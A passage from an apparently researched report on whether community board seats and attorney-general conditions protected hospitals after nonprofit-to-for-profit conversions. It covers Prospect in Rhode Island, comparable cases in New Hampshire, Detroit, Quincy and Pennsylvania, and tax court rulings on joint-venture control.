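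That request probably went too far. Prospect's lawyer had told the court in June that the company had documented the whole $50 million for the attorney general. Affiliated Monitors, which monitored Prospect for the attorney general and later checked HCA's compliance at Mission, eventually found that Prospect had met its 2014 capital commitments, according to GoLocalProv's *Neronha's Consultant Gives Approval for Conversion of CharterCare's Ownership*. Both sides could be right about the facts, because Prospect may have spent the money on the hospitals without ever presenting the spending to the nonprofit as the agreement required.

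If so, the result resembles the charity-care revision at Mission. The nonprofit had a say over the largest investment in the hospitals, but Prospect never asked it to vote. Skipping a vote on spending harms patients less than skipping a vote on closing a ward, and the hospitals may have got the same equipment either way. But this is the best-documented decision that should have gone to the nonprofit, and the receivers' evidence indicates that it didn't.

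The nonprofit probably sued the four directors it had appointed to the joint company's board, along with the four that Prospect appointed. The *Stipulation of Dismissal*, which ended the case, names eight individuals as defendants, as well as the companies and investors. The joint company had eight directors, and one of the eight defendants has the same name as the man who chaired the nonprofit's board in 2014. The parties settled under an agreement dated 30 December 2020 and dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring them again. No court found that any of the eight defendants had done anything wrong.

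### What became of the community body

The nonprofit was put into liquidation before it could make much use of its board seats. The Fatima pension plan had gone into receivership despite the $14 million, and its receiver, Stephen Del Sesto, became involved in the decision about the put option. The April 2019 order let the nonprofit share the company's figures with him, and a settlement then awaiting a federal court's approval would give him sole say over the timing. The order for the third extension, in November 2019, mentioned only his judgment. In December the court appointed another receiver, Thomas Hemmendinger, to liquidate the nonprofit and the two old hospital corporations.

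The nonprofit had bargained for the stake to keep a local voice in the hospitals. The receivers saw it mainly as an asset that might raise money for pensioners and other creditors. That was their job, and the pensioners were local people too, but someone trying to get a good price for a stake examines the books for different reasons than someone trying to keep a maternity ward open.

This weakness was there from the start. A community-held seat depends on the body that fills it, and CharterCARE Community Board came out of the sale with debts and no endowment. Dogwood, though reluctant to sue, could pay for a monitor every year. Grantmaking money would not have given the Rhode Island nonprofit more votes, but it would have helped it survive and hire its own accountants before 2018.

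### Decisions above the board's level

The board's list covered the joint company and its subsidiaries but not the parent company, Prospect Medical Holdings in Los Angeles, although the hospitals depended on it to cover their losses.

In 2013 the parent had paid $88 million to its main investor. Prospect assured Kilmartin's office that this was a one-time event and that it planned no similar payment in the foreseeable future. Kilmartin's accountant accepted that Prospect could afford its promises but warned that other deals or worse results might limit what it could spend. In 2018 the parent's owners took out hundreds of millions of dollars in dividends, and by 2021 its liabilities exceeded its assets by $1 billion, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Decision* (2024). Peter Neronha, who was attorney general by then, wrote that calling the reliance on those assurances "misplaced"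 was an understatement.

Community directors could not have stopped the dividends even if they had held all eight seats, because the board governed only the Rhode Island company. They could have refused a merger of that company or a cut to its services, but they could not have made the parent keep enough money to pay for those services.

Kilmartin's 30 conditions did not fill the gap. Eleven lasted only three years, ending in mid-2017. These included the duty to send the state copies of notices under the sale contract and a requirement that the proceeds of any sale of hospital property stay with the hospitals. Prospect had to report on capital spending until it met its commitment, but this duty did not restrict dividends.

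In 2019, Prospect sold the land and buildings under its hospitals in other states to Medical Properties Trust, a property investor, and then paid rent on them. When the hospitals could not pay, Prospect had to borrow more from the same investor. The Rhode Island hospitals seem to have stayed out of this arrangement, and the nonprofit's stake may deserve some credit. Neronha's restrictions on such deals came only in 2021, so they cannot be the reason. Having a part-owner that was already in court may have put Prospect off, or Prospect may simply not have wanted another state review. There is no evidence that the board ever voted on such a deal.

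### What the attorney general did in 2021 and 2024

Neronha was able to intervene when Leonard Green, a private-equity firm, planned to sell its stake in Prospect to the company's other owners. State law required his approval, which he gave with conditions in the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Decision* (2021). Prospect had to put $80 million in escrow, where a third party would hold it as security. It also had to cover the hospitals' operating and capital costs, invest at least $72 million, stop charging management fees, and get the attorney general's approval before making any significant transfer or pledge of the hospitals' assets.

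Three years later, Neronha wrote that without the escrow the two hospitals might already have closed. He also credited the other conditions with leaving them in a stronger position than Prospect's hospitals elsewhere. He is judging his own work, and the comparison with other states is imperfect because the Rhode Island hospitals had also avoided the rent. Still, none of the measures he singled out relied on a director's vote. They relied on money Prospect had already handed over and on his power to go to court, which he used in 2024 when he said that Prospect was breaking the conditions.

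In June 2024 Neronha ruled on a plan to sell the hospitals to the Centurion Foundation, a Georgia nonprofit that specialises in financing property. Centurion had never run an acute-care hospital. It would put in no capital of its own and would borrow about $160 million, of which $80 million would go onto the hospitals' balance sheet. It had dropped an earlier plan to hire a hospital management firm and refused to cover future losses, but it would still collect a fee. Neronha thought he had grounds to refuse, but he approved the sale because the alternative was to leave the hospitals with an owner that might be close to bankruptcy.

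His conditions again dealt with the board. The Rhode Island Attorney General's *Attorney general imposes significant conditions proposed hospital ownership change* blames past poor management on "distant and self-interested owners". To prevent a repeat, the new board must follow specified governance practices and include local and community input. It may not sell, mortgage or pledge the hospitals' assets without the attorney general's approval. Prospect and Centurion also had to pay for a turnaround consultant whom he approved. He later clarified and amended some conditions, for instance to specify which accounts Centurion must supply in a year without audited ones.

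The rule on pledging assets departs most clearly from the 2014 design. Kilmartin had relied on the board as the safeguard, because its community directors could say no. Neronha kept a place for local people on the board but gave his own office a veto, so the directors cannot mortgage the hospitals' buildings by themselves. A change of owner partly explains this. Centurion is a charity with no shareholders to pay, but it planned to buy the hospitals entirely with borrowed money, and even conscientious local directors might well agree to pledge the buildings if the alternative was missing payroll.

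The veto also moved to the attorney general's office, which, unlike CharterCARE Community Board, will not run out of money. Prospect could ignore the community board's letters for months with few consequences. An attorney general who holds $80 million of the company's money is harder to ignore, though Neronha still had to sue. His office also still needs somebody local to report that a ward is emptying. The directors could do that if the company tells them.

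Neronha's 2024 conditions on the board would take effect only if the sale closed. When he approved it, the hospitals' new parent still needed federal tax-exempt status before it could issue the bonds, and Centurion would not close without the $160 million. He said the sale would probably close no earlier than September or October 2024, and warned that it would not go through if the tax exemption was refused. Until the sale closed, Prospect would keep the hospitals under the 2021 conditions.

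## Did local boards fare better in other hospital conversions?

Local boards mostly did not fare better elsewhere. Four other conversions left some record of what a local body did when the owner and the town disagreed, and there is no sign in any of them that a board kept a service or a hospital open. Local bodies got some money in New Hampshire and Detroit, and a foundation in Pennsylvania gained time by going to court.

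| | Frisbie, New Hampshire | Detroit Medical Center | Quincy, Massachusetts | Crozer, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | HCA, 2020 | Vanguard, 2010; Tenet from 2013 | Steward, 2011 | Prospect, 2016 |
| Local body | Advisory board, plus trustees | Monitor with seats on advisory boards | Local governing board | Successor foundation |
| Source | Sale contract and state conditions | Attorney general's condition and sale contract | Sale contract | Sale proceeds |
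| Who chose the members | HCA three, foundation three | The old nonprofit chose six | Contract lists doctors, community leaders and executives | An independent charity |
| Strongest power | Consent right over service changes, with an exception for losses | Being told, and checking the owner's reports | Consultation, because Steward could overrule it | Right to sue over the sale contract |
| Term | Five years for services, ten for trustees | Ten years | Ten years for services, with a way out after about seven | No fixed term |
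| Result | $750,000 of new money; maternity ward closed | $2.3 million extra for two hospitals | No known effect; hospital closed in 2014 | Delay; all four hospitals closed by May 2025 |
| How it ended | Trustee rights run to 2030 | Final report after ten years | Presumably with the hospital | The hospitals closed |

### A maternity ward in New Hampshire

Frisbie Memorial, an 88-bed hospital in Rochester, New Hampshire, lost $15.7 million on operations in 2019. Its trustees agreed that year to sell it to HCA, which had just bought Mission. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Proposed Acquisition Transaction Involving Frisbie Memorial Hospital and FMH Health Services, LLC* (2020) describes the terms. HCA and the successor foundation each appointed three members of an Advisory Board, and HCA needed the board's approval to change the hospital's services, its promised building projects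 or its charity-care policy. For ten years, the foundation could also nominate as many trustees as HCA could to the board of the company that ran the hospital. Frisbie had both an advisory board like Mission's and board seats like those in Rhode Island.

HCA promised to keep maternity care and other listed services for five years, but the contract also let it end any service that lost money for 12 months in a row, counting from the first anniversary of the sale. HCA would then notify the foundation, which could dispute HCA's finding that the service had lost money. This process seems to have bypassed the Advisory Board, because the state's conditions treat a request to the board and a notice to the foundation as separate events.

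The state's lawyers worried that HCA would try to drop services within 24 months. They required HCA to reimburse the board or the foundation up to $15,000 for professional advice on any such proposal, which is too little to pay for much of an audit. They also lifted a ban on competing with HCA for maternity care, so that someone else could open a maternity ward if HCA closed its own.

By late 2022, HCA wanted to close Frisbie's labor and delivery unit. Frisbie's chief executive said the hospital had delivered fewer than 100 babies in the past year, too few for its doctors to meet their accreditation requirements, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HCA hospital approved to end labor and delivery services after $2.75M settlement*. The foundation objected, and the attorney general opened a review.

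They settled in March 2023, about three years into the five-year promise, and the ward closed. Becker's reported that the foundation would receive $2.75 million from HCA. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Settlement reached regarding closure of labor and delivery services at Frisbie Memorial* (2023) shows that the foundation already held $2 million of this and HCA only lifted restrictions on spending it, so $750,000 was new money. In return, the foundation withdrew its objection and the state ended its review without announcing whether HCA had broken its promise. The settlement omits how much money the ward had lost, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) noted, so outsiders can't tell whether the exception applied.

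The state's announcement does not mention the Advisory Board or the trustees. In Granite Post's *You can't be born in Rochester anymore*, the owner of a local coffee business claims that a campaign they led delayed the closure and secured the money. That is a participant's account, but it fits a settlement negotiated by HCA, the foundation and the attorney general.

The Frisbie closure affected the state's next negotiation with HCA, over the much larger Catholic Medical Center in Manchester. In the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Proposed Acquisition Transaction Involving Catholic Medical Center and Manchester Health Services, LLC* (2025), officials wrote that the closure had made them more worried about maternity care. They obtained stronger protection for it, extended HCA's commitments from five years to ten, and gave their own department the means to enforce them. However, HCA may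 still end a service that loses money for 12 months, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), so the exception that probably decided the Frisbie case remains.

During that second purchase, HCA Healthcare published an article on its website in which a Frisbie trustee praised the company's record in Rochester. The trustee may be sincere, and others in the town may agree, but a trustee who helps the owner buy another hospital does not seem like much of a check on it.

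### Detroit's ten-year monitor

Detroit Medical Center was a nonprofit hospital system known for treating patients who could not pay. In 2010 it agreed to sell its hospitals to Vanguard Health Systems, a for-profit chain in Nashville that promised to invest $850 million. Michigan's attorney general, Mike Cox, approved the sale on conditions. One condition was that the old nonprofit continue as "Legacy DMC" and monitor Vanguard's performance, as WKAR's *Michigan attorney general OKs DMC-Vanguard deal* (2010) reported.

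Legacy DMC told the state in a letter that it had six unpaid representatives on the advisory boards of Vanguard's Michigan company and the individual hospitals, and that its parent board had nominated a director to the board of Vanguard itself. The Rhode Island nonprofit had no seat at that level.

The seat on Vanguard's board lasted less than three years. It ended when Tenet, a larger chain based in Dallas, bought Vanguard in September 2013. But the six local representatives stayed, and Tenet acknowledged that the promises in the sale contract now bound it, according to Legacy DMC (2019).

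Legacy DMC had to check seven of those promises, but it relied largely on a report that the owner wrote. In Detroit Medical Center's *2015 Annual Report to Legacy DMC*, for example, the company reported that it had complied with the charity-care policy and described its plan to become one of the country's top 15 academic medical centres.

The promise to invest $850 million was the easiest to check, and Legacy DMC got a result on it. Some of the money arrived late, and the owner eventually agreed to spend another $2.3 million, described as interest, on the Sinai-Grace and Detroit Receiving hospitals, according to a press release from Detroit Medical Center. That is about a quarter of one percent of the promised amount, but it is still the greatest success a local body had in any of these conversions.

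Legacy DMC had more trouble with promises that were hard to measure. It publicly raised concerns about "the perceived deterioration in the quality of patient care", Bridge Michigan reported. It had also repeatedly asked for proof that the owner was supporting medical research, and wrote that the company had not presented "a credible case", according to another Bridge Michigan article. Bad publicity may have hurt Tenet, but there is no sign that it was penalized.

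The dispute with Wayne State University's doctors is harder to interpret. When their partnership with the hospitals looked likely to end, Legacy DMC announced that it would ask Tenet how it planned to keep its promises on teaching and research, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tenet may be in hot water if DMC, Wayne State partnership ends*. In September 2018 the hospitals and the doctors signed a new five-year agreement (Detroit Medical Center, 2018). Legacy DMC's questions might have helped, but the hospitals also had their own reason to keep a group of more than 300 physicians.

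Legacy DMC issued a final report at the end of its ten-year oversight agreement. Legacy DMC's chair, Dick Widgren, told Bridge Michigan that he hoped the gains would not be lost. By then the owner had spent the promised $850 million, so the Detroit conversion may simply have gone fairly well on its main financial term. It is unclear how much credit the monitor deserves, since Vanguard had signed a contract to spend the money anyway.

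### The veto that Quincy's council held

Steward Health Care, a chain then controlled by the private-equity firm Cerberus, bought the bankrupt Quincy Medical Center in 2011. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Quincy Medical Center Transaction* (2011) lists seven matters a local governing board would be responsible for, including budgets, borrowing above $500,000 and strategic plans.

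The local board's listed powers were weaker than they looked. The Steward subsidiary's own directors could overrule the board. On services, the list covered "additions or conversions" that amounted to substantial changes, but did not mention closures.

Steward had also promised to keep the hospital open for ten years, although after about seven Steward could close it if it had lost money for two years and Steward gave long notice. On 6 November 2014, a little over three years after the state's approval, Steward announced that the hospital would close on 31 December. The World Socialist Web Site (2014), a partisan outlet, reported that city councillors complained at a public hearing that Steward had not consulted them. Steward's announcement, *Patients Will Have Uninterrupted Access to Their Doctors*, described weekly meetings since October with a task force of officials, union leaders and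 health experts. The attorney general's office warned that the closure could break both the sale contract and state law, according to RevCycleIntelligence.

Closed-door negotiations followed. Open Media Boston's *The Demise of Acute Health Care in Quincy, Massachusetts*, a campaigner's account, lists the participants as Steward, the mayor's lawyers, the unions and representatives of the city council, the attorney general and the health department. The local governing board is not on the list. It may have discussed the closure elsewhere, but it would presumably have been included if it had any real power over the decision.

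The hospital closed on 26 December, five days earlier than Steward had first announced. A satellite emergency department opened the next morning, according to Steward Health Care's *24-Hour Satellite Emergency Department to Open on December 27* (2014).

Emergency care was the one service whose closure the city could veto. Quincy's hospital had belonged to the city until 1999, when a state law let it become a nonprofit. The law allowed the hospital corporation to end a major service only if two-thirds of its governing board agreed. Ending emergency services also required the approval of the city council and the mayor. The attorney general expected the deed to Steward to carry the same terms. Steward presumably chose the directors of its own subsidiary, so the two-thirds rule would have given the city little protection after the sale. The veto would have given it more, because Steward could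 not choose the mayor.

The veto may not have been what saved the emergency department, since the unions and the state were also pressing for it. The campaigner thought the compromise was weak, partly because it guaranteed the department for only a year and patients who needed a bed would have to pay for a second ambulance ride. Still, the department was open during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the state held a hearing on Steward's proposal to close it, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *Department of Public Health Hearing on the Proposed Closure*.

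### A lawsuit in Pennsylvania

Prospect, the company that owned the Rhode Island hospitals, bought the four-hospital Crozer-Keystone system near Philadelphia in 2016. Most of the $300 million price went to debts and pensions, according to Delco Today's *Sale of Delco's Largest Healthcare Provider Nears Completion* (2016). The Foundation for Delaware County received $55 million. The foundation, rather than a local hospital board, led the fight over closures.

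By 2022 Prospect had shut wards at all four hospitals. When it planned to close Delaware County Memorial altogether, the Pennsylvania foundation sued to stop it. The foundation could sue because it had been involved in the original sale, according to WHYY's *Prospect Medical Holdings reaches deal to halt litigation*. CharterCARE Community Board had also sued Prospect, but mainly to see documents.

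The lawsuit led to a court-approved agreement that paused the case for 270 days while Prospect looked for a buyer. According to WHYY's *Prospect Medical Holdings agrees to sell Crozer Health to a nonprofit*, Prospect had 20 days to ask for proposals, interested parties had 30 days to apply, and the chosen buyer had to finish its checks by day 140. This came close to an initiative right, but it could not guarantee a sale. Delaware County Memorial closed in 2022, and Prospect had not sold the rest of Crozer Health when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2025.

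That March the foundation and Pennsylvania's attorney general negotiated a reprieve. The foundation committed $20 million, more than a third of what it had received from the sale, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2025). Charitable money from selling the hospitals thus went to keeping them open under the buyer. The foundation, the state and the county together put up $40 million, which kept Crozer going for a few weeks, PhillyVoice reported. The county objected that Prospect had broken a local law requiring a closure plan 180 days in advance. Crozer closed in May 2025 and laid off about 2,600 people. That left the county with two hospitals, according to CBS News' *New owners of Crozer-Chester Medical Center plan to restore essential health care*.

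### Three conversions with too little to compare

The table omits three more sales because the record covers the sale conditions and the hospitals' later troubles, but not how any local board behaved.

The largest of these conversions was Steward's 2010 purchase of six Massachusetts hospitals from Caritas Christi, a Catholic charity. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010) recorded that a local governing board would continue at each hospital "in function and general composition". Steward also promised to keep all six hospitals open for three years, and to close one in the following two years only if it was losing money. Carney Hospital in Boston, one of the six, closed in August 2024 during Steward's bankruptcy, almost nine years after the last of those promises expired. CBS News reported that the state could not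 force it to stay open. It is unclear whether Carney's board influenced Steward in the 14 years before the closure.

The other two cases are Prospect's 2016 purchases in Connecticut. For the hospitals in Manchester and Rockville, state officials first proposed a nonvoting seat on each local board for an ombudsman from that hospital. They then replaced the ombudsmen with community representatives who had full voting rights, according to the Connecticut Department of Public Health's *DPH's Office of Health Care Access Issues Final Decision in ECHN*.

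Prospect later ended services at Rockville. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that a 2025 settlement with the state required Prospect to give public notice of these past terminations and hold a community forum within 60 days. If the state had to require this notice, the representatives' votes had probably done little to keep the town informed.

At Waterbury Hospital, the third of Prospect's Connecticut hospitals, state officials appointed an independent monitor in November 2024 to oversee patient care. *Independent monitor appointed to oversee CT's Waterbury Hospital amid healthcare violations* (Klein, 2024) reported that the order also disclosed a $60,000 fine. *State permits Yale New Haven Health System to acquire Prospect hospitals* (Yale Daily News) reported that officials again required community representatives on the boards when they agreed terms for Yale New Haven Health to buy all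 three hospitals. After Prospect's bankruptcy, the hospitals went to other buyers instead.

None of these bodies is known to have replaced a chief executive. In Fort Wayne, Indiana, doctors tried to buy the Lutheran Health Network from its parent company, Community Health Systems, which rejected the offer and then fired the network's chief executive while local people protested. A member of the network's advisory board resigned, writing that he could not "stand idly by", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Recent actions by CHS cause Lutheran Health advisory board member to resign*. Resignation seems to have been the strongest protest open to him, but the case is weak evidence about conversions because it is not clear that one created this board.

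### How much can the hospital cases show?

Reporters and lawyers go where a hospital is closing, and so did the Senate Budget Committee's staff. Their report, *Profits Over Patients*, found that private-equity-owned operators had failed to keep at least seven promises to a hospital in Ottumwa, Iowa. Nobody investigates when an owner mentions a possible closure to a board, hears that the town would be furious, and drops the idea. If boards mostly work this way, their successes would be nearly invisible. Frisbie's Advisory Board could have prevented other cuts that no newspaper reported.

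There is some bias in the other direction, because owners and regulators both like to publicise agreements. The $2.3 million in Detroit is on record because the hospital company announced it, and the Frisbie settlement looks larger in headlines than in the state's account.

A bigger difficulty is that the cases are not independent. Except for those in Fort Wayne and Ottumwa, all the hospitals discussed so far, including Mission and the two in Rhode Island, went to four buyers: HCA, Vanguard, Steward and Prospect. Steward and Prospect went bankrupt, and their hospitals might have closed under any kind of local board, because the power to veto a closure does not provide the money to keep a hospital open. Many of the hospitals were also failing before the sale. New Hampshire's officials thought that Frisbie probably would not survive without HCA, in which case Rochester might have lost its emergency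 department as well as its maternity ward.

Larger studies avoid some of these problems, but they measure other things. Massachusetts had Steward pay $1.5 million for five years of monitoring, which looked at costs and services. When presenting the first year's results, the state's Attorney General warned that one year of data was not a reasonable basis for conclusions about Steward. Juniper Advisory's *Community Considerations for Hospital Transactions* cites a statistical study, published by the Commonwealth Fund, which found that conversions had no effect on charity care. Juniper advises on hospital sales and so has an interest in the answer, and Hall found a decline at Mission. Even if the study is right, it compares hospitals that converted with hospitals that did not, so it cannot show whether a converted hospital does better with a local board.

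To find that out, someone would have to compare conversions that had similar finances and buyers but different boards, and collect the requests that owners withdrew as well as those that boards voted on. Without that, the cases are better evidence of how a board can be bypassed than of how often it happens. Frisbie's loss exception and Quincy's overriding directors were in the sale terms before either sale closed, so a regulator could have spotted both by reading the terms.

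## When do courts say that board seats amount to control?

Courts have examined when board seats amount to control most closely in tax cases. A charity that puts its hospital into a joint venture with a for-profit partner can stay exempt from federal income tax only if the partner does not control the venture, so judges and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) have had to decide who holds control. They have been sceptical of boards split equally between the partners. A charity with half the seats can block its partner's proposals but cannot pass its own, and both the Tax Court and a federal appeals court treated that as a serious weakness. Even so, a Texas jury found in 2004 that one charity with half the seats had kept control.

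### Why a tax case turns on control

Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts organisations that operate "exclusively" for charitable purposes, though courts allow an insubstantial amount of other activity. Treating the sick is not enough by itself, since for-profit hospitals do that too. The IRS looks for signs that a hospital serves its community, such as an emergency room open to people who cannot pay, a medical staff open to any qualified doctor, a board of independent local people, and surpluses that go back into buildings, teaching or research. A hospital can qualify without having all of these.

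When a charity puts its hospital into a partnership with a for-profit company, tax law treats the partnership's activities as the charity's own. The charity must prove that the company's gain is only incidental to the charitable work. In *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained how control affects this question. If the for-profit partner has "formal or effective control", the court presumes that the venture serves that partner's interest in profit. If the charity keeps control, the court presumes that the venture mainly serves charity.

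### Two invented hospitals

The main guidance is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998), a revenue ruling, which is an official statement of how the agency applies the law to a set of facts. It gives two examples of ventures that differ in who runs them. In both, a charity needs money for its hospital and puts everything it operates into a limited liability company (a business whose owners set most of its rules by contract) with a for-profit hospital chain. Each owner's share matches what it contributed, and the charity plans to spend its share of the earnings on health grants.

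| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Charity three, chain two | Charity three, chain three |
| Votes needed for a major decision | Three, so the charity's directors can act alone | Four, so at least one of the chain's directors must agree |
| Decisions reserved for the board | Budgets, payouts to the owners, key executives, buying or selling facilities, large contracts, changes in services, renewing or ending the management contract | Budgets, payouts above a set minimum, key executives, unusually large contracts |
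| Directors' duty | Community benefit comes before profit | No charitable duty |
| Day-to-day manager | An unrelated company, with a five-year contract that both sides must agree to renew | A subsidiary of the chain, which can renew its own five-year contract |
| Top executives | The board chooses them | Two former managers from the chain, whom the charity has agreed to approve |
| Charity's tax exemption | Kept | Lost |

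In Situation 1, the charity's three directors can add a service, replace the chief executive or let the manager's contract lapse, even if both of the chain's directors object. The charity therefore has initiative rights as well as the power to refuse. Because it appoints most of the board, it also has the fifth and strongest power in the Fairhaven example.

The charity in Situation 2 can only veto the few decisions on its list. IRS staff called this "at best a veto power only" in the *Update on Health Care Joint Venture Arrangements*. The list omits changes in services, so the chain's manager could apparently close a maternity ward without a board vote, unless the closure appeared in the annual budget.

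Tax Notes' *IRS Releases Whole Hospital Joint Venture Revenue Ruling* (1998) gives the IRS's full objections to Situation 2, which go beyond the vote count. The company's rules do not require it to treat poor patients. The charity cannot start a programme to meet a new health need unless one of the chain's directors agrees. The charity's directors get most of their information from two executives with ties to the chain. The manager can sign any contract that is not "unusually large" and can extend its own appointment.

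CharterCARE Community Board in Rhode Island matched Situation 2, the example that failed, on votes and management, but its list of protected decisions was better.

The two examples differ in almost every respect, so they do not show which difference matters most. A charity might have half the board seats but also a contract that imposes a charitable duty, or the power to dismiss the chief executive. Courts had to decide such cases one at a time.

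### Redlands: a veto the charity had used

Redlands Community Hospital in California wanted to offer more outpatient surgery but lacked the money and experience to build a centre. In 1990 its parent charity joined a subsidiary of Surgical Care Affiliates (SCA), a national chain of surgery centres, to buy 61 percent of a for-profit centre two blocks away. The charity put in about $1.1 million, 70 percent of it borrowed from SCA, and then created a nonprofit to hold its stake. The IRS refused to exempt the nonprofit from tax, and in 1999 Judge Thornton of the U.S. Tax Court agreed with the IRS in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*.

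Each side chose two of the venture's four managing directors, who decided by majority vote. The nonprofit had used its half of the votes to block several proposals for new procedures at the centre. Thornton gave this little weight, reasoning that these vetoes kept the centre from expanding but gave the nonprofit no control over how the centre handled the surgery it already did. The nonprofit could not make the centre offer a service that the town needed, or change its prices, without the vote of at least one SCA director.

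If the two sides deadlocked, the agreement let either of them send the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision would be final. In principle, the nonprofit could have used this to carry a proposal over SCA's objection, which a veto would not allow. But the arbitrators only had to apply California law and did not have to consider charitable aims, so Thornton saw no reason to expect them to favour the nonprofit. A clause telling them to put community benefit first might have made arbitration useful to the nonprofit.

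SCA's role as manager probably hurt the nonprofit's case more than the split board did. An SCA subsidiary managed the centre under a contract that ran for at least 15 years, and the subsidiary could extend it by another ten. It earned 6 percent of the centre's revenue and set most of the charges to patients. The nonprofit could not send the manager a notice of termination without an SCA director's vote. One SCA officer had signed the contract for both the manager and the centre.

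An agreement gave the parent charity a separate right to check the quality of care. It lapsed after a year, and although the contract required the parties to negotiate a new one, Thornton found no evidence that they did. The nonprofit's lawyers told the court that they had learned of the lapse only in April 1998, about seven years later.

The centre gave no free care to poor patients, before or after the charity arrived. Patients on Medi-Cal, California's public insurance for the poor, accounted for 0.8 percent of its procedures. The nonprofit's investment returned an average of 27.4 percent a year over the first four years. Redlands is therefore a weak test of whether equal board seats matter, since nearly all the other evidence pointed the same way. Thornton wrote that he had treated no single factor as crucial. The Ninth Circuit adopted his reasoning in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner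 of Internal Revenue* (2001).

### St. David's: half the seats, the chair and the chief executive

St. David's, a charity that ran a hospital in Austin, Texas, had a stronger case. In 1996, under financial pressure, it formed a partnership with HCA, the chain that later bought Mission and Frisbie. St. David's contributed all its medical facilities and received 45.9 percent of the partnership. HCA contributed its Austin-area hospitals and held the rest. Each side appointed half the board, and a measure needed a majority of each half, as on Mission's advisory boards. In 2000 the IRS revoked the charity's tax exemption, retroactive to 1996. St. David's paid its 1996 tax under protest and sued for a refund.

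St. David's had negotiated several powers that the Redlands nonprofit lacked. It named the board's chair. It chose the first chief executive, subject to approval by HCA's directors, and could remove any chief executive on its own. The partnership agreement required the manager, HCA's subsidiary Galen, to run the hospitals for the community's benefit. St. David's could cancel Galen's contract if Galen endangered the charity's tax exemption, and in some circumstances it could ask for the partnership to end.

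The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas thought this was clearly enough for control and ruled for the charity without a trial. "Voting strength is more than just a numbers game", he wrote in *St. David's Health Care System, Inc. v. United States of America*. He thought the chair gave St. David's great influence over the board's agenda, and the power to dismiss the chief executive gave it influence over the daily running of the hospitals.

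In November 2003 the Fifth Circuit set aside the district court's ruling. In the court's opinion, Judge Garza considered what the charity, St. David's, could have done with each of its powers if HCA had objected.

St. David's board seats gave it a veto. The judges reasoned, as in Redlands, that St. David's could use the veto to stop the partnership from undermining its charitable goals but not to make it take new action to further them. The veto covered only major decisions. The opinion's examples include budgets, large debts, a change of mission and the sale of substantially all the assets, but not the closure of a single service. Holding the chair added little power, because no member could act alone for the board.

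The power to remove the chief executive looked more promising, since St. David's did not need HCA's agreement to use it. However, the partnership agreement required the chief executive to report every year on how much charity care the hospitals gave. It seems that nobody wrote such a report for 1996, or for any year until the IRS began its audit in 1998. St. David's did not claim to have punished the chief executive for this. The judges thought that if the charity could not enforce a rule about charity care itself, it might not be able to enforce much else. (It is also possible that St. David's could have enforced the rule and didn't care to, which would be a different problem.)

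Galen's management contract ran until 2050, as long as an HCA affiliate remained a general partner. St. David's could sue if Galen neglected the community, but the judges doubted that it would go to court over every bad decision. They accepted that the right to cancel the contract gave St. David's some control, but were unsure whether it would cancel without HCA's consent or could make sure that the next manager was any better.

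The power to end the partnership was the least convincing. The trial judge had believed that St. David's could use it whenever the hospitals failed to serve the community, but the appeal court read it as applying only after a change in the law. Even then, neither partner could compete in the Austin area for two years after a break-up. HCA could accept that because it had hospitals across the country, but St. David's had nowhere else to operate. The judges therefore doubted that HCA would take a threat to end the partnership seriously.

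The judges also noticed how the deal began. St. David's entered the partnership because it needed money, while HCA wanted to enter a new market, so the charity may have accepted terms it disliked. This imbalance is common in hospital conversions and is one reason to be wary of the powers that sellers announce at closing.

The appeal court sent the St. David's case back because the evidence was too uncertain to settle the question of control without a trial. On 4 March 2004 a jury decided that the charity had kept enough control to protect its charitable purposes (Sullivan and Mack, 2004, *Court Decision and IRS Revenue Ruling Provide Additional Support*). The government did not appeal. The charity's chief executive said that a loss could have cost it nearly $40 million in back taxes, interest and penalties, according to HealthLawBlog's *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case*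 (2004).

The jury gave no reasons, according to Mondaq's *Federal Jury Issues Taxpayer Favored Ruling in Whole Hospital Joint Venture*, so nobody can tell which power persuaded it. The jurors may have thought that the power to dismiss the chief executive was a real threat, or they may simply have trusted a local hospital that dated from the 1920s. The appeal court's reasoning is still law in its region. Half the seats can be enough for control there, but the charity has to show what other powers it could have used.

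### Control over the part that matters

Two months after the verdict, the IRS described a third arrangement, intermediate between its earlier examples. As Sullivan and Mack describe it, a university and a company set up a joint venture to train teachers by video. Each appointed three of the six directors. The university alone approved the curriculum, training materials and instructors, and set the standard for passing. The company alone chose the sites and technical staff. Both owners had to agree on everything else. The IRS concluded that the university kept its tax exemption.

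The university did not need a majority of the board because it had an initiative right on the one subject it cared about, where nobody could outvote or block it. A hospital version might let the charity set the charity-care policy by itself and leave catering contracts to the company. Those terms would be harder to write, though, because staffing budgets affect patients as much as any policy does. The venture was also a small part of the university's activities, whereas St. David's had contributed its whole hospital. The IRS did not say that the same terms would be enough in a case like that.

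Promises that a nonprofit could not enforce continued to fall short of establishing control. In *Determination Letter 201744019* (2017), the IRS revoked the exemption of a nonprofit that had leased its hospital to a for-profit operator. The lease required the operator to maintain an acute-care hospital and a charity-care policy, but the IRS decided that the nonprofit could not enforce a community-benefit standard or keep ultimate authority over the hospital.

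### Whom does a community director work for?

In the tax cases, courts assume that directors appointed by the charity will vote for its purposes. Company law can make this difficult, because a director generally owes duties to the company and its owners, not to the body that filled the seat.

The difficulty is greatest in a wholly owned subsidiary. The leading decision in Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, is Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern, which the state's supreme court decided in 1988. Panhandle, a pipeline company, owned Anadarko, an oil and gas producer, and was about to distribute Anadarko's shares to its own stockholders. Before the distribution, Panhandle had contracts between the two companies changed in its favour. Anadarko later sued, arguing that its former directors had owed duties to the people who were about to receive the shares. The court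 held that while Panhandle owned all of Anadarko, the directors' duty was to manage it in the interests of Panhandle and Panhandle's stockholders.

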